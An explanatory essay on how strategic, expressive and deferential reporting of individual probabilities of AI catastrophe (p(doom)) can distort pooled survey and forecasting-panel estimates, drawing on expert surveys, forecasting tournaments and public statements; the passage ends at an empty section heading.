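# How strategic reporting of individual probabilities distorts pooled estimates of AI catastrophe risk

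## How individual estimates of AI risk become one number

Some AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all of humanity, or leave people permanently without control over their own future. There are no past cases from which to estimate how likely this is, so researchers ask people for their own probabilities. They combine the answers with a formula, called a pooling rule, and publish the result, often as a single percentage. Each person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom", though people do not all mean the same thing by doom.

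Some of the answers behind these figures may not be honest. Someone who believes the probability is 10% could state 30% because they want governments to act, or 1% because they fear heavy regulation. Either answer would be a strategic report, which is a stated probability that differs from the respondent's belief and is chosen to influence readers, the pooled figure or a decision. A sincere report equals the belief. How far strategic reports can distort a published figure depends on the pooling rule and the question. It also matters that nobody will check most of these answers against events.

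### Pooling rules

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Odds of o convert back to a probability of o/(1 + o). For small risks the two numbers are nearly equal (a probability of 1% is odds of 0.0101). Near certainty the odds are much larger than the probability (99% is odds of 99, and 99.9% is odds of 999).

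Suppose five people state 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Four pooling rules turn those answers into four different figures.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the five answers and divide by five | 13.6% |
| Median | Take the middle answer | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest, average the other three | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the five odds, take the fifth root (0.0655), convert back to a probability | 6.1% |

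The mean is the right figure for a reader who is sure that one of the five estimates is the true probability but has no idea which. It is also the rule most sensitive to a single extreme answer. In the example, the 50% answer contributes 10 of the 13.6 points. The median is the middle answer, so it would still be 5% if the highest answer had been 11% or 99%. A trimmed mean is a compromise, and the analyst has to decide beforehand what share of the answers to discard at each end.

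The geometric mean of odds, the least familiar of the four, amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Doubling the odds therefore counts the same at any starting point, so going from 1% to 2% weighs about as much as going from 33% to 50%. The rule fails if anyone answers 0%, because it multiplies everyone's odds together and a single zero makes the pooled estimate zero.

Real estimates of AI risk are distributed much like those in the example. Most people give low numbers and a minority give very high ones, so publishing the mean instead of the median can triple the figure.

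### Surveys of AI authors

The largest source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts runs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, in which 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those contacted. According to the lead researcher's *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), the team wrote individually to around 20,000 authors and paid those who answered. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on risk would have no special reason to take part.

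The team put the question about catastrophe in several ways.

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome, because humans are unable to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Machines that outdo human workers at every task, once they exist, prove "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

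The team randomly assigned each respondent one of the first three versions, and nearly everyone also answered the fourth. The median in the third row is twice the median in the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability should not exceed the one in the first row. No individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two versions, but a writer can honestly summarize what AI authors said in 2023 as either "5%" or "10%".

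The means range from about two to more than three times the medians, which is the skew described above. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the three extinction questions, so high answers are not limited to a few outliers.

These are still the newest published results of the series. Grace ran another wave in 2024 and in October 2025 described its results as coming soon, but AI Impacts had not released them by June 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers on other questions, in which more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure is the share of respondents who hold a preference, so it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

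### Forecasting panels

A second kind of source is the forecasting tournament, which gives fewer people more time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters. Some were experts in the risks in question, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They forecast alone and then in teams, over four stages, and wrote out their reasons. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the AI results as medians.

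The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing more than 10% of humans to die within a five-year period, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. After the two groups had spent months reading each other's arguments, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, nearly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since 2025 the institute has sent regular batches of questions to the panel, which includes several hundred experts (computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy), as well as superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a catastrophe with the same threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. It requested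 separate answers for two scenarios for 2030, one with slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, in which AI equals or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
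| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last two rows are the most recent panel figures on this question. Each gives the probability of catastrophe if AI develops as its scenario describes, so a reader who wants one overall probability has to decide how likely the scenarios are. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the difference between the rows as a fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve.

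It is probably a mistake to read the table as a trend. The LEAP experts look less worried than the tournament's AI experts were in 2022, despite four more years of fast progress. Even their figure for rapid progress is lower than the tournament experts' unconditional 12%. But only 30 AI experts answered the tournament question, and LEAP draws on a much wider range of professions, so a change in who answered could account for the whole difference.

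The estimate depends more on how bad the outcome has to be than on any of this. In the same LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures for 2050 are 1% and 5%.

### People who work on AI risk

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, surveyed attendees that February and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

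That is five times the AI authors' median on the broadest question they were asked, and most of the respondents had already decided that these risks were worth a career. The gap is even larger for a group without that professional commitment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median between 40% and 60% for audience members at a Harvard event who answered an adapted version of the AI authors' question before the event began.

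The summit question also asked about something different, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The wording did not mention AI, so either outcome would count even if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic caused it. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment covers. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence, even if today's kind of humans no longer existed. Two people with the same expectations about the coming century could therefore have sincerely given very different numbers.

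The same vagueness makes it hard to compare the summit figure or the authors' figure with those of the forecasting panels. If AI systems took permanent control but harmed nobody, that would count as a disaster under the first two wordings (if the loss of control were severe enough) but not as a catastrophe for the panels. A war with AI-designed weapons that killed a billion people, after which society recovered, would count only for the panels. Extinction is the only outcome that every definition covers, and of these sources only the tournament asked about it separately.

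### Lists of public statements

The fourth source is compiled without a survey, by journalists and volunteers who collect what well-known people have said in interviews and posts and present the numbers together. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios in September, lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%; Elon Musk at around 20%; Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gave no number but said that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

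The entries on such lists seldom answer the same question. Scribner notes that some speakers mean literal extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Time limits and conditions also vary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Some statements give only a lower bound. CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that the researcher, whose warning made news in September 2026, put the chance at "more than 10%". One person can also appear with different numbers on different lists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which describes Wikipedia's collection,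 has Hinton at 50%.

A list of estimates comes with no rule for combining them, so readers do it informally. The four people on the Axios list who gave numbers have a mean estimate of 38% and a median of about 19%, using the midpoint wherever they gave a range. Both figures exclude LeCun, who declined to give a number. He is clearly the least worried of the five, so leaving him out raises the median and almost certainly the mean, even though nobody misreported anything.

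### Why extinction forecasts go unscored

Scoring gives forecasters on ordinary questions a reason to be honest. A scoring rule rewards or penalizes a forecaster based on the probability they stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes their expected score by stating exactly what they believe.

The simplest example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. If the event happens, the fine is (1 − p)², where p is the stated probability; if it does not, the fine is p². A forecaster whose real belief is q therefore expects a fine of

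q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster states. The second is zero when p equals q and grows with the distance between them, in either direction. Someone who believes 10% and says so expects a penalty of 0.09. If they say 30% to alarm people, they expect 0.13. The extra 0.04 adds up for a forecaster who exaggerates like this on hundreds of questions.

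The penalty for misreporting disappears when the question is about extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to impose the penalty. If it does not, a question about 2100 will close after many of the forecasters have died. Scoring forecasts only if humanity survives would be worse than not scoring them at all, because the penalty would then always be p², where p is the reported probability, and forecasters would minimise it by reporting 0% whatever they believe.

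Somebody could in principle score a forecast of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, because the date is close and there would be survivors. But the score would give experts only a tiny incentive to report honestly. Suppose an expert believes the LEAP median for slow progress, 0.08%, but states 1%, more than twelve times as much. Under the quadratic rule, the exaggeration adds less than 0.0001 to the expected penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, is stricter about small probabilities, but the expected penalty still rises by less than 0.01. Even a weak wish to influence policy could outweigh that.

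The author survey pays people for taking part, not for being right, so it does not try to solve this problem. The tournament tried to solve it for questions that ran past 2030 by using reciprocal scoring. Hadshar explains that each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best scored higher. These predictions can be scored within weeks, without waiting for 2100.

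People who were better at predicting other forecasters' answers also tended to give lower risks. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people, against 3% for the whole group. Hadshar interprets this cautiously. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the world, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had discussed forecasts with one another at length, and familiarity alone might explain that.

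A more basic problem for honesty is that the score depends only on a participant's prediction about other people. Someone who wanted to raise or lower the published median could predict the others as accurately as possible, earn the full reward, and still enter any number as their own belief.

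## What counts as a strategic report

A respondent who faces no penalty for a false answer may still give an honest one. An honest respondent may also write down a number that is not quite what they believe, because they rounded it or misread the question. To keep these cases apart, it helps to split the stated probability r into three parts:

r = b + s + e

Here b is the respondent's belief when asked, s is the strategic shift, and e is error, meaning any other difference between the answer and the belief. Suppose someone believes 12%, decides that about 27% would alarm people enough, and rounds that up to 30%. Then b is 12 points, s is 15 and e is 3. Readers see only the 30%, so they can't tell this answer from that of a respondent who sincerely believes 30%.

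The shift is zero unless the stated number differs from the respondent's belief and the respondent chose that number to influence someone. The attempt need not succeed, and the respondent need not know which pooling rule the analyst will use, though knowing it helps in choosing a number that will have the intended effect. Exaggerating with good intentions, such as to save lives, still counts.

Forecasters can try to influence what readers think of them, as well as what readers think of the risk. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines reputation, competition for accuracy and bias in one model of how forecasters behave. In models of this kind, a forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to move their forecast towards what everyone already expects. On AI risk, a forecaster who believes 40% could therefore report 15%, which would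 be deflation even if they had no opinion about policy.

The error term may not average to zero, so a group can overstate a risk without anybody intending it. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans for the percent chance that they would develop dementia. They then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded, and let people who had rounded give a better one. Compared with the second answers, the first tended to be too high when the probability was very small and too low when it was large. Few people have a motive to misstate their own risk of dementia in a survey. If people report small probabilities of an AI catastrophe the same way, some of the published risk is unintended error.

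The table applies the two conditions to seven imaginary respondents.

| Respondent | Belief | Answer | Strategic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants ministers to act | 12% | 30% | Yes (inflation) |
| Wants to prevent regulation | 12% | 2% | Yes (deflation) |
| Wants to show which camp they belong to | 12% | 90% | No (expressive) |
| Reached 40% alone, then moved after hearing others | 12% | 12% | No (deferential) |
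| Prefers to state only a minimum | 12% | "At least 5%" | No (the statement is true) |
| Dislikes the question | 12% | None | No (there is no report) |
| Works in AI and has talked themselves into optimism | 2% | 2% | No (sincere but biased) |

Real cases are harder to sort, mostly because the belief column is missing.

### Loyalty and self-persuasion

A clear example of an expressive report comes from a 2017 survey in which the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was obviously smaller in the photographs, but about 15% of Republicans picked it, compared with 4% of Democrats. The difference was very probably due to Republicans who picked it to show support for Trump.

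Political scientists often use "partisan cheerleading" for both the motive of registering support for one's party and the motive of influencing the survey's results. The two are worth separating when probabilities are pooled. If respondents were told that their number couldn't change anybody's mind or move any published figure, an expressive respondent would still give the same number, while a strategic one would no longer have a reason to depart from their belief.

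Some people who follow the AI debate closely think expressive reports are common in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, complained that p(doom) works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his complaint and raises the worry that the number measures mood and affiliation more than it predicts anything. Both are impressions of a community, and neither includes a count of how many people answer this way.

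Sincere bias from motivated reasoning is easier to confuse with strategy. Few people have already settled on a probability of extinction, so they form one when asked, from whatever comes to mind. An engineer at an AI company may think of colleagues' safeguards, and a campaigner may think of the latest incident. If they believe the resulting numbers, their interests have distorted b, but their reports are sincere and s is zero.

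Even in political surveys, where researchers can check the facts, they have struggled to tell insincere answers from sincere ones. Matthew Graham's review of 44 American studies, described in PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, examined treatments meant to make answers less partisan, such as paying people for correct ones. On average, these shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs by about a quarter, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. But payment can make people think harder as well as answer more honestly, so the reduction isn't all due to less misreporting. Malka and Adelman had already argued, in *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), that the evidence for insincere answers is limited and ambiguous. A large gap between two camps is therefore weak evidence that either is misreporting.

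### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is the best-known candidate for a strategic report on AI risk. News coverage usually gives it as 10% to 20%, as the Axios list does. In a recorded Q&A in June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He added that 10% to 20% was a plausible figure that took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

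That may not be an admission of deflation, though it sounds like one. People who discuss forecasting distinguish between what someone concludes from the arguments and what they conclude after also considering that other sensible people disagree. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the history of this distinction and cites Gregory Lewis, who called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The first, also called an independent impression, can take account of other people's reasons but leaves out the bare fact that they hold their views.

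If Hinton's all-things-considered belief is 10% to 20%, his public figure is sincere and deferential. If he still believes the risk is over 50% and gives the lower figure because the higher one would sound extreme, he is deflating his report. His explanation fits deference better, since he described the lower range as more plausible once he takes other people's opinions into account. He also volunteered the higher number on camera, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to hide it. However, his phrase "I don't say that" suggests he is holding something back.

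The amount of deference would be large, but not strange for a question that nobody can test. Hinton's impression is 50%, his public figure is 15%, and the AI authors' median of 5% can stand in for what other people think. To get from 50% to 15%, he would have to give other people 78% of the weight if he averaged probabilities, or 59% if he averaged the logarithms of the odds.

The two numbers are probably why lists disagree about Hinton. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives only the figure above 50% and correctly labels it a personal estimate. TechSpot accurately reported the 10% to 20% figure.

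### Counting the same opinion twice

People who adjust their probabilities toward others' views can report them honestly and still distort a pooled estimate. *EA Concepts*, a short explainer posted on the EA Forum, describes two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and says so. Max initially thought 80%, but he averages the two figures to get 70%. When Aaron asks for his view, Max says 70%, and Aaron averages that with his own 60% to get 65%. Aaron has counted his own opinion twice, because Max's 70% already included it. Aaron's final answer gives 75% of the weight to his own initial impression and 25% to Max's, although both men meant to weight them equally.

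Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, shows the same ingredients in a real estimate of AI risk. Robins assigned probabilities to a chain of claims about AI and multiplied them to get an "inside view" of 42.22%. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel, however, had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%. Robins gave that figure 60% of the weight:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

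Robins calls the 60% largely arbitrary and mentions that a logarithmic adjustment was also possible. Applying the same weight to the logarithms of the odds would have given a much lower figure, 4.9%. A year earlier, Robins had published 3.38%, based on an inside view of 37.5% and a much larger discount. The published number thus rose fivefold in a year, while the inside view rose by less than five percentage points.

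Suppose five people answer a survey. One is a forecaster with an excellent record who thinks the risk is 1%. The other four have studied the question for themselves, but each, like Robins, gives that forecaster's estimate 60% of the weight.

| Respondent | Own impression | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted forecaster | 1% | 1% |
| Second respondent | 11% | 5% |
| Third respondent | 21% | 9% |
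| Fourth respondent | 41% | 17% |
| Fifth respondent | 61% | 25% |
| Mean | 27% | 11.4% |
| Median | 21% | 9% |
| Highest minus lowest | 60 points | 24 points |

Everyone in the table is sincere. An analyst who takes the mean of the stated probabilities intends to weight all five people equally, but the trusted forecaster's impression gets 68% of the weight, 20% directly and 48% through the other four people's answers. Those four people's own impressions get 8% each. The analyst can't see this in the answers. The five people also appear to agree much more than their private impressions did, since three of them privately reached a number above 20% but only one reports a number that high.

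The distortion gets worse if someone then combines the survey with a separate forecasting panel. Say a reader averages the trusted forecaster's 1% with the mean of the other four to give the two sides equal weight. The result would be 17.25% using the four impressions, but it is 7.5% using the stated probabilities, because the forecaster's opinion then accounts for 80% of the weight.

Deference may produce the better estimate, 11.4%, if forecasters with good records deserve extra weight. Even so, the analyst should choose that weight openly and apply it once. Here the respondents have already applied a weight of their own, so anyone who later corrects for track record will count it twice.

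Deference hides disagreement even when everyone defers equally. If all five people moved halfway towards the group's average impression of 27%, they would state 14%, 19%, 24%, 34% and 44%. The mean would still be 27%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers would halve, and a reader might mistake the narrower spread for independent agreement among the experts.

### Signals, lower bounds and silence

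People rarely admit to reporting strategically. A LessWrong commenter came close when answering a question about whether the p(doom) people give is their independent impression or their betting odds. The commenter said it depended on who was asking and why, and that much of the time the reply was a "signaling answer", neither a true estimate nor a wager they could make.

That fully meets the first condition, because the commenter says the number differs from the belief. The commenter's aims were more mixed. Some were attempts to influence the listener, namely to seem smart, to win donations for a preferred cause and to change people's behaviour, so at least some of these answers are strategic. But the commenter also wanted to have an interesting conversation and draw out what the other person thinks. We can't tell from the comment whether the stated numbers are higher or lower than the belief.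 The comment also describes conversation, where the speaker can see the audience, and someone who does this at a party might be candid in an anonymous survey. It shows that the behaviour exists but provides almost no evidence of how common it is.

Stating only a lower bound is a different and more respectable habit. In a 2021 discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, complained that writers in the effective altruism movement had a record of understating their estimates in public. One example was a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, which gave transformative AI within 20 years a chance of "at least 10%" with moderate robustness and at least 1% with high robustness. Bensinger granted that a lower bound is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action a writer recommends. But readers don't learn the writer's actual estimate, and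 they remember the lowest number in the writer's range.

A true lower bound is not a strategic report. Someone who believes the risk is 40% and says "more than 10%" has said nothing false, whatever they hoped readers would infer. An error arises only if a compiler records the answer as 10%, which is 30 points too low. Lower bounds can also convey almost no information. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have each said only that the risk is above zero, which is compatible with both 0.1% and 90%.

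Bensinger's other example is harder to classify. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger thought that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have given more than 10% to a closely related claim. If the people at 80,000 Hours privately believed 20%, publishing a range that stopped at 10% was deflation. If they had considered the researchers' views and disagreed, the range was sincere. We can't tell which from Bensinger's complaint, and Carlsmith doubted that the researchers were as worried as Bensinger said.

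Some people who worry about AI catastrophe have reasons to understate their probabilities rather than inflate them. In a discussion of MIRI's communications, one commenter pleaded with the organisation to stop emphasising its near-certainty. The commenter argued that it hardly mattered whether a probability above 99.9% was correct, because it "sounds crazy" and could discredit the whole case for caution. The commenter suggested stressing that experts disagree widely, which is true and involves no personal estimate, and did not ask MIRI to publish a lower number that its leaders don't believe. Another participant, who was not speaking for MIRI, answered that it would be dishonest for people who are sure to present themselves as unsure.

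Neither participant proposed a strategic report, but the motive for one is plain. A MIRI researcher who believed 99% and wrote 60% in a survey to seem reasonable would be deflating the figure to increase concern. The direction of a misreport is thus an unreliable guide to the politics of the person making it. Lower numbers from MIRI would not prove deflation, because they could also reflect a changed belief or the correction of a figure that was never Yudkowsky's. The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky had not stated 99.9% for some time, and If Anyone Builds It calls the 99.999% that Hinton once attributed to Yudkowsky "an insane degree of confidence".

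Other people decline to give any number. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, told an interviewer, "I am not particularly confident in my answer," and said that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. A refusal can be strategic, since a sceptic might stay silent to avoid lending the exercise credibility, but it can't be a false report because it states no probability. If people on one side refuse more often, the pooled figure is distorted by a selection effect, as it was when LeCun was left out of the average on the Axios list.

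### Beliefs without an exact value

All of this assumes that b is a single number, which many people who think about AI risk would deny about their own b. Asked for a probability in 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepted an interviewer's range of between 10% and 90%. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has said that his figure might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

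A respondent's honest answer may be "somewhere between 2% and 30%". On one view, the respondent has no belief more exact than that range, so any number within it is sincere and a strategic shift begins only outside it. Stating 45% would inflate the belief by 15 points. Stating 30% would not inflate it at all, even if the respondent chose 30% because it was the most alarming number in the range. An uncomfortable consequence is that a campaigner and an industry lobbyist with exactly the same belief could report 30% and 2%, a fifteenfold difference, without either of them misreporting anything.

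The opposing view is that a vague belief still contains a best guess, which the right comparison will reveal. An interviewer could privately ask the respondent whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are red, then change the share of red balls until the two seem equally likely. The share at that point is b. Someone who reaches 8% this way and then publishes 30% for effect has inflated their estimate. A belief can have both a best guess and a range, as in Carlsmith's report, which gives about 5% and a range from 0.1% to 40%. One objection is that some people would say the catastrophe is more likely than drawing a red ball from a 1% urn and less likely than drawing one from a 40% urn, but honestly have no idea about anything in between.

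The dementia survey suggests that both kinds of people exist. When Giustinelli and colleagues let respondents answer with a range, nearly half had no precise probability, and their ranges had a median width of 20 percentage points. Others had rounded at first and could give an exact number when the interviewer pressed them. Dementia is a familiar disease with a known frequency, so vagueness about extinction from AI is probably at least as common.

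One of their results makes it harder to use the range to detect lying. About 30% of the people with imprecise beliefs first gave a single number that fell outside the range they gave moments later, though they had no evident reason to deceive anyone. A number outside a respondent's own range may therefore reflect ordinary carelessness, and a number inside it can't be called a misreport without evidence of a more exact private belief.

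Even if a respondent agrees to treat the middle of a range from 2% to 30% as their belief, the middle depends on the scale. It is 16% on the ordinary probability scale and 8.6% on the log-odds scale. A respondent who states 16% has reported sincerely if they believe 16%, but has inflated their estimate by more than seven points if they believe 8.6%.

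## Whether gaps between surveys show strategic reporting

It is rarely possible to tell from a single answer whether the respondent believes it, so people who suspect strategic reporting usually compare groups. Safety researchers give much higher numbers than other AI researchers and have something to gain from high numbers, so these critics argue that some of the difference must be exaggeration. Similarly, they argue that people whose income depends on selling AI understate the risk. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the gap is larger than sincere answers would produce, even allowing for differences in the respondents and in the wording of the questions.

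### Motives to overstate and to understate

Anyone whose salary, grants or standing depends on AI being dangerous has a reason to state a high number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that people in the AI safety community also claim a high p(doom) to signal commitment to the cause, though they don't count how many do. Such expressive reports would raise the average as much as strategic ones.

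Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how scoring can motivate forecasters to exaggerate small risks. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who exaggerates small risks receives almost no penalty. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million scored forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better than one who was perfect except for never going below 1%. They conclude that a forecaster with only a vague estimate should report the higher end of their range.

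That conclusion goes too far. The report with the lowest expected penalty is the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible. If a forecaster thinks the true figure is between 0.01% and 10%, with each tenfold step equally likely, that average is about 1.4%. This is well above the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale (0.3%) but far below 10%, and reporting it is sincere.

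The motives to understate apply mostly in public. Rob Bensinger, who complained in 2021 about low published estimates, listed several. People who think a new danger is probable may call it unlikely but worth attention, to sound like sober scientists rather than crackpots. Bensinger thinks this pressure helped lead scientists and institutions to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. Pessimists may also worry that a panic would speed up a race to build AI or lead to badly designed regulation, or that others would blame them for it. And some people may prefer not to state a view far from the default because it takes more work to defend.

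AI companies could gain by understating the risk, which reassures customers and regulators, or by overstating it, which makes their products sound powerful and can distract from harms that are already happening. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven calls vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

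If working for a company shifted people's answers much in one direction, industry researchers should answer differently from academics. Grace and colleagues found that both groups gave a median extinction risk of 5%. In a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Only 18 respondents worked in industry, so the slight difference between industry and academia could easily be chance.

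The much lower score among safety researchers could have arisen without misreporting. Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the arguments. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who have read different things can sincerely reach different conclusions. But worry also leads people to read, so it is unclear which came first. There were also only ten safety researchers, most recruited through one fellowship.

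### Whether safety work pays enough to motivate inflation

The dispute over money began in 2023, after the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament appeared. Readers of an online forum were trying to explain why the tournament's AI experts were much more worried than its superforecasters. One commenter wrote that AI safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to inflate the danger. Another replied that safety research wouldn't make a list of the top 1,000 careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. The first answered that a safety worker's job security and standing depend entirely on the risk being high.

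The first commenter has a point, because a modest salary can matter a great deal to the person who earns it. But a third participant noted that, by the same reasoning, AI developers would play down the risk, and experts on nuclear war and climate change would exaggerate theirs. The argument applies to every profession, so it can't show which one is misreporting. It also can't show whether someone is lying about the risk or has come to believe in it because of their job. And it may not have applied to the tournament, which recruited experts on AI generally, not safety workers in particular.

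The tournament's other questions allow a rough check. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calculated that the nuclear experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, or 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was almost eight. The gap between specialists and superforecasters was therefore not unique to AI, and anyone who attributes it to AI safety funding would need to find a similar incentive in the nuclear field.

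The institute also found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Someone trying to win money for AI safety would have no reason to promote rival causes. A general tendency to expect disasters explains the pattern better, although someone who wanted the public to take every extinction risk seriously would also give high estimates for all three.

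Differences in who joined the tournament and who stayed could also explain much of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts who volunteer to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. Another thought selection could also affect the superforecasters, because those who conclude that the risk is high may leave forecasting to work on AI safety.

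Some participants in the 2023 dispute argued that superforecasters predict better than experts, which would suggest that the experts' estimates were inflated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since weakened that argument by finding that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those results can't test anyone's probability of extinction by 2100, but they give no reason to treat the superforecasters' figure as correct and the experts' higher figure as exaggerated.

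The audience at the Harvard event shows that a large gap can arise among people with no obvious financial stake. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 45 worked outside academia, about half of them outside science, and 13 were retired. Before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the AI authors'. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares give several reasons for the difference. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they had to choose from seven ranges, only one of them below 5%.

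Kestin and Soares add that career choice could bias AI researchers' estimates downwards, since people who expect a technology to end in disaster are less likely to work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because they think a belief in AI's power to change the world attracts people to the field and makes a terrible outcome seem more plausible to them. Neither pair measures the effect, so we don't know whether career choice raises or lowers the authors' 5%.

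### Two surveys of safety researchers

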